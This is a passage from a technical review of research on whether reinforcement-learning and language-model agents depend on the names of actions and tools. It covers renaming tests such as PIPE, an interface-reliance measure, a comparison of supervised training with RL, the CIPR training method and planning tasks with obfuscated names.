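Their alternative, Headless-AD, has no such units. At every training step, the program gives each action a new random vector. The transformer receives the vectors of the available actions, followed by a history written with the same vectors, and outputs a vector x. The agent can then choose action i, with vector eᵢ, with probability

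P(i) = exp(x · eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(x · eⱼ)

or simply take the action with the largest x · eᵢ. The vectors carry no information about what the actions do, so the transformer has to infer that from the history. After training on the same 50 actions, Headless-AD performed about equally well with permuted labels, with the 75 unseen actions and with all 125. On the larger sets it even did better than Algorithm Distillation models that Sinii and colleagues had retrained for those sets. The design has a size limit, because they make the vectors perpendicular to one another, and a space with n dimensions has room for only n such vectors.

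Later work includes permuted actions among its standard tests. In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a grid world with 120 possible action permutations, 108 for training and 12 for testing. They favoured training histories in which the original agent improved steadily, and report that this helped all three in-context methods they tried on every task. The possible permutations are much easier to cover in training than the possible renamings of a network, since the training set includes 90% of them. The full training set is also large, with 100,000 steps per permutation and 10.8 million in total.

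Newer methods don't automatically give agents the ability to infer new actions. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) examined agents for tasks with very large numbers of actions, including a maze with 5⁴ = 625 actions. When it shuffled the actuators (the parts that carry out the agent's movements) without retraining the agents, every agent failed to reach the goal, even two that had done well in the original maze. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers don't yet know why recent in-context agents generalise better than early ones.

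### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the agent can recognise roles before it acts, and on what it may do in the new task.

| Situation | First method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roles are visible, and few training variants are available | Built-in invariance | The design may leave out useful information |
| Roles are visible, the agent must read names, and a program can generate many variants | Random renaming | The agent may fail on other kinds of names |
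| Roles are hidden, and a few mistakes are cheap | An agent that learns from its history, with random or symmetric action codes | It wastes its first actions on finding out what they do |
| New tasks differ in more than names, and the agent can practise for many episodes | MAML or ordinary further training | Practice may cost more than it gains |
| Roles are hidden, and mistakes are expensive | A description of the new names, or practice in a safe copy | The description or the copy may be wrong |

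Designers can combine these methods. Headless-AD, for example, uses random codes, a network without fixed action units, and learning from history. With only five training variants, building invariance into the network is a better start than relying on a general network to learn to ignore the names. MAML loses its main advantage if the task allows no practice.

Early mistakes can be serious enough to rule out experimenting. Suppose one unlabelled button opens a door and another ends the episode. An agent that tries buttons in random order will press the fatal button before the door button half the time, however many harmless buttons there are. Better learning can't reduce that risk on the first attempt, because the agent has no evidence about which button is which. A label that correctly states a button's role removes the risk.

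## Renaming tests on language-model agents

Identifier binding can still be a problem for language models. Developers often train them further on particular tasks with the same tool names throughout, and this can make the models depend on those names. Without such training, a model may cope better with new names, because it can read a label that describes a button's role and has seen a wide variety of names before it starts a task. ReAct, which had no training on the simulated network, won 95% of its episodes there with reassigned addresses.

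Most renaming tests change the names of tools or actions but keep their descriptions in the prompt, so an agent can work out what a new name means by reading the description.

### Renaming the actions

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* examines models trained to imitate trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a stronger model doing a task. Its test, PIPE, renames the actions with synonyms, such as "press" for "click", in one version and with meaningless symbols in the other. The tasks and the effects of the actions stay the same. The researchers ran PIPE in 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym collections.

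Scores dropped most in AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a request. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Trained on AgentBench trajectories | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | Yes | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | Yes | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b | Yes | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
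| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

GPT-5-mini is an exception among the models without this training, because it handled synonyms but almost never succeeded with symbols. Agent-FLAN is an exception in the other direction. Its developers designed its training to avoid dependence on a particular format, and its scores barely changed in the other five AgentBench environments. But in two of those it scored 2.5 or less with the original names, so those scores could not have dropped much.

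The GPT models differ from AgentLM in much more than this one kind of training. A fairer comparison uses the same model before and after, which the researchers did in AgentGym with two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models. Qwen3-8b had three quite different results:

| Environment | Trajectory training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
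| ALFWorld (household tasks) | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

In ALFWorld, training raised the model's score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by more than 10 points with either set of new names. In SciWorld, the model kept less than half of its improvement when the names changed. In WebShop, it kept nearly all of its improvement, although AgentLM had failed almost completely at the same kind of task. Training on trajectories therefore doesn't always cause identifier binding.

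*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* suggests that models learn what tools do if there are few tools and many examples, and memorise names if there are many tools and few examples. This fits the results on ALFWorld and SciWorld, which have many actions. But WebShop has only two actions, and AgentLM still memorised their names. The number of examples, the underlying model or the wording of the prompts may matter more than the number of tools.

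These agents' errors are good evidence that they depend on names. After "click" became "press", one trained agent kept using "click", even though the environment replied each time that it should use "press". Models without trajectory training rarely did this, except in a database environment, where Gemma 3 4B used old names about seven times per task after the switch to synonyms.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, every score is a multiple of 5%, which fits 20 test tasks rather than the 50 the researchers list. If there were 20, a fall from 45% to 40% would be a difference of one task.

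### Measuring a preference for the old names

The researchers also measured which names an agent prefers when both are available. They listed every action twice, under its original name and under a synonym, and counted how often the agent used each. They ran everything a second time with the listing order reversed and averaged the counts, so that a preference for whichever name comes first would cancel out. Interface Reliance (IR) is then

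IR = exp( (1/K) Σ log [ (n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1) ] )

where K is the number of tasks, and n_old and n_new are the average counts for one task. A value of 1 means no overall preference. Suppose an agent uses old names nine times and new ones never in one task, and old names once and new ones four times in another. The two ratios are 10 and 0.4, so IR is √(10 × 0.4) = 2.

Training on trajectories increased IR in some environments. In SciWorld, it rose from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8b. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, the middle-sized AgentLM reached 15.5. But GPT-3.5, without this training, scored 2.72 in an environment based on operating-system commands. A value above 1 may just mean that the original name is more natural, so it is best to compare each trained model with the same model before training.

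A preference for old names is also different from a need for them. In WebShop, the two AgentLM models tested had IRs of 1.00 and 0.93, yet they failed when the old names disappeared. Perhaps they used both names equally when they could see both. But an agent that never calls either name also gets an IR of 1, because one is added to each count, so the IR should be reported with the number of calls. After training, Qwen3-14b had an IR of only 1.13 in AgentGym's ALFWorld, but it lost an average of 15 points there when the names changed.

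The dependence on names can also grow and then shrink during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8b on AgentBench trajectories for eight passes through the data. In the database environment, the model's score with the original names rose early while its score with new names fell. With more training, the score with new names recovered and the gap narrowed. A developer who looked only at the score with the original names might have stopped training when the dependence was strongest.

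### Supervised and reinforcement training

Reinforcement learning (RL) might produce less dependence on names than imitation, because the agent has to try actions and learn from the results. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools. The tools looked up details such as coordinates, phone numbers and ticket prices, and many questions required several tools in sequence. The researchers trained one copy on 6,050 example solutions and another by RL, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting.

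They then changed one tool at a time and ran 880 test questions. In the "identity erasure" test, they replaced a meaningful name with a random one, such as Tool_a2fb, and kept the description the same. In the "semantic trap" test, they kept the tool's familiar name but changed its description to rule out its old use, and gave the original job to a tool with a new name. The table shows the percentage of its ordinary accuracy that each agent kept after changes to the distance, coordinates and adult-price tools, in that order.

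| Agent | Ordinary accuracy | Kept with name erased | Kept in the semantic trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 77, 79, 74 | 78, 65, 70 |
| Supervised, 200 steps | 66% | 68, 64, 90 | 78, 49, 32 |
| Supervised, 800 steps | 82% | 73, 83, 81 | 63, 69, 50 |
| RL, 40 steps | 54% | 101, 95, 98 | 92, 93, 82 |
| RL, 160 steps | 82% | 93, 92, 89 | 76, 88, 78 |
| RL, 280 steps | 91% | 96, 100, 87 | 75, 80, 70 |

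The RL agent after 160 steps and the supervised agent after 800 have the same ordinary accuracy, so they make the fairest pair. The RL agent kept more of its accuracy in all six comparisons.

Overall accuracy understates the damage, because most questions don't need the tool that changed. Erasing the distance tool's name lowered the supervised agent's accuracy from 82% to 60%. If about a third of the questions need that tool, the agent now fails most of those questions. The final RL agent lost less than 4 percentage points in the same test.

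Even a small change to a name could lower the supervised agent's accuracy, which fell from 82% to 67% when get_adult_cost_by_name became get_1_adult_cost_by_name. The same change lowered the final RL agent's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Lv and colleagues write that supervised agents become more dependent on names as training continues, but their results don't show a steady trend. Between steps 200 and 800, the supervised agent improved on two of the three tools in both tests. The share of its accuracy that the RL agent kept in the semantic trap did fall steadily, from 92, 93 and 82% on the three tools after 40 steps to 75, 80 and 70% after 280. But the agent also got better at the task, and its average accuracy in the trap rose from about 48% to 69%.

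The paper argues that RL does better because penalties for wrong calls push the agent to read descriptions. This is plausible, but the two agents also differed in other ways. For instance, the supervised run used a learning rate 30 times as high, which may have moved the model further from what it had learned in pretraining. Running each method with several learning rates would help separate these explanations.

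More varied examples can also improve supervised training. Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the examples with altered ones, which included rewritten tool names, unexpected error messages and unsolvable tasks. In the semantic trap with the price tool, the supervised agent then lost 4% of its accuracy instead of 50%. Altering only the names and descriptions reduced the loss to 15%.

### A result that seems to disagree

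Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, report that RL widened the gap between familiar and changed interfaces. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to call tools and tested it on 2,501 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. RL raised its ordinary accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, but its average gap across three groups of changed interfaces grew from 29.8 to 32.7 points. The groups give a more detailed picture:

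| Test | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 63.7% | 73.3% | – | – |
| Typos and distracting tools | 59.9% | 71.6% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Better tool added, user asks for it | 24.2% | 29.3% | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Better tool added, user states no preference | 17.7% | 20.9% | 46.0 | 52.4 |

The wider gap comes entirely from the last two groups, where the researchers added a slower or more expensive copy of the correct tool. The copy kept the familiar name, and the correct tool got a new one. This change is much closer to the semantic trap than to a cosmetic renaming. In the last group, the user also never asks for a cheap or fast tool, so choosing the copy may not be a mistake.

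Whether RL appears to help also depends on the measure. Lv and colleagues use the share of ordinary accuracy that a model keeps in the changed tests. By that measure, RL made the model slightly more robust, raising the share from 53% to 55%. A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved both by that measure and by the gap in accuracy, which fell from 10.2 to 8.4 points.

A test closer to pure renaming produced a much smaller drop. Tajdini and colleagues replaced all the tool and argument names with neutral ones such as function_01 but kept the descriptions. The 3B model trained with RL fell from 73.3% to 70.7%, and the 4B model fell from 84.8% to 84.6%.

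The two studies are therefore compatible. In both, RL-trained agents did fairly well with neutral new names but worse when a familiar name was given to the wrong tool. Only Lv and colleagues compared RL with supervised training, so the other study can't show which training method makes agents depend more on names.

### Training an agent to treat equivalent tools alike

Several training methods are designed to make agents read tool descriptions. Function masking replaces tool and argument names with random strings during training. Multi-interface training also varies other features, such as the order of the tools and the wording of their descriptions. But it scores each version separately, so an agent can do well by learning a different shortcut for each.

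Tajdini and colleagues add a direct comparison between versions. Their method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), has three parts:

- **Canonical names.** A translator turns forecast(city, date) into function_01(arg_01, arg_02) and leaves the descriptions alone. It also runs when the agent is in use, and converts the agent's calls back into the real names.
- **Paired interfaces.** Each training example has a second version with new neutral names and a shuffled list. Every tool in it also has a worse twin, which might be slower, out of date or missing an argument that the task needs.
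- **A penalty for disagreement.** The agent loses points if it would choose differently under the two versions.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here q(a) is the probability of choosing action a under the canonical interface, p(a) is the probability of the equivalent action under the altered one, and the sum includes the option of calling no tool. The penalty is zero when the probabilities match. If the agent chooses between two tools with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the canonical interface, but 0.5 each under the altered one, the penalty is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

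The program created the altered version, so it can match equivalent tools and compare them by what they do, as equivariance requires. The twins don't exist in the canonical interface, so any probability the agent gives them incurs a large penalty.

CIPR calculates this penalty in two ways. The first renames the tools throughout a finished response and compares the agent's probabilities at each point where it chose an action. The second has the agent respond separately to each version and compares the averages, because a longer list of tools may call for different reasoning.

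Most of the benefit comes from the first two parts. These are the average accuracies across the three groups of changed interfaces:

| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, original names | 40.6% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary RL, canonical names added afterwards | 49.5% | 73.4% |
| RL on paired interfaces, canonical names | 54.2% | 79.7% |
| The same with the penalty (CIPR) | 56.1% | 80.7% |

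The penalty added 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger one, but its benefit is uncertain because each setting had only one training run. Canonical names helped the 3B model but hurt the 4B model until it trained with them. The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because the tests with canonical names average over two orderings of the tools.

The order in which tools are listed can have a large effect. One version of the 3B agent was trained without shuffling and with a single added tool in place of the twins. With the names removed, it could still use a tool's position in the list as a shortcut. It was right 71% of the time when the better tool came first and 17% when the worse one did.

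A penalty for disagreement can also reward an agent for doing nothing. Thakur and Singhal's robot teams similarly satisfied their equivariance penalty by all taking the same action. Among 30,012 altered test items, the CIPR version of the 4B model called no tool on 388 more items than the ordinary RL version did. That is only about 1% of the items, and CIPR still had far fewer failures overall.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. In simulated customer-service conversations, the 4B CIPR agent had the smallest gap in scores between ordinary and changed interfaces, but the ordinary RL agent scored higher under every condition. On RoTBench, a test with corrupted tool and parameter names, the 4B agent got 39.7% of the altered items right with CIPR and 49.0% with paired interfaces alone.

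### Synonyms, neutral names and swapped names

Tajdini and colleagues also applied CIPR to AgentLM-7B in WebShop. They trained a copy of the model to make the same choices as the original under canonical names, and to keep making those choices when the neutral names changed.

| Names the agent sees | Original AgentLM-7B | After CIPR |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical names | 75.7 | 81.0 |
| "Find" and "press" | 5.5 | 76.0 |
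| "Search" and "click" swapped | 0 | 0 |

The original model scored 78.9 with its usual names. It lost only about 3 points with canonical names but nearly all of its score with two ordinary synonyms. A simple need for the words "search" and "click" doesn't easily explain this. The small loss with canonical names also differs from the PIPE result, where meaningless symbols reduced the same model's score to 2.4.

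The difference may arise because the translator replaces names throughout the conversation, including earlier turns, which could give the model a consistent pattern to follow. Or it may arise because the translator still accepts the old names. Counting how often the model writes the old and new names would distinguish these explanations.

Even the retrained model failed when the names were swapped, so that "search" selected an item and "click" ran a search. Each name now suggested the wrong action. An agent trained on neutral names has practised reading descriptions when the names mean nothing, but ignoring a misleading name is harder. Tajdini and colleagues therefore keep the translator in place after training, so that the agent never sees the misleading names.

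The same was true in function calling. When the familiar name belonged to the more expensive or slower tool and the user asked for the cheaper or faster one, the 3B CIPR agent chose correctly 60.5% of the time with canonical names and 28.7% with the original names.

### Planning with meaningless names

The tests described so far renamed actions and sometimes their arguments. Planning puzzles allow a more complete renaming. Each puzzle has a formal description of the objects, the possible actions and the goal, and a program can replace every name in it with a random string. The logical structure stays the same, so conventional planning software is unaffected.

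*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly generated tasks of eight kinds, such as stacking blocks, pushing boxes and delivering packages. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The researchers added Gemini 3.1 Pro after first releasing the study in November 2025.

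| Model | Solved with meaningful names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Without meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the best conventional planner in the study, which solved 234 tasks. Gemini's drop of 14 tasks could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 13 tasks if the two sets of attempts were independent. But every model that solved any tasks solved fewer with random strings, which makes a real effect likely.

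The score also doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of reasoning when the names were meaningless. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the score of a model with a lower limit might drop more.

Memorised puzzles could explain some of this success. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure alone, including the box-pushing game Sokoban. However, recognising the puzzle evidently didn't protect it from the change of names, because its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 across those four and from 141 to 134 across the four it never recognised.

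Meaningful names don't always help. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write Python programs that solve whole families of planning problems. Some programs were policies, and others were value functions, which guide a search by estimating how far a state is from the goal. Before asking, the researchers replaced names such as "dog" and "kitchen" with labels such as o1 and o3.

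The test used 90 problems in each of ten families, and a difference of at least three in the number solved counted as a change. Without meaningful names, the value functions did better in three families and worse in two. The policies did better in one family and worse in two, though they still solved every problem in three families.

Chen and colleagues do not know why removing names would help. For each family, they had three language models write ten programs each and kept the one that did best on small practice problems. Another round might produce a different best program, so part of the difference could be luck. Repeating the process several times with each set of names would show how much of the difference is due to luck.
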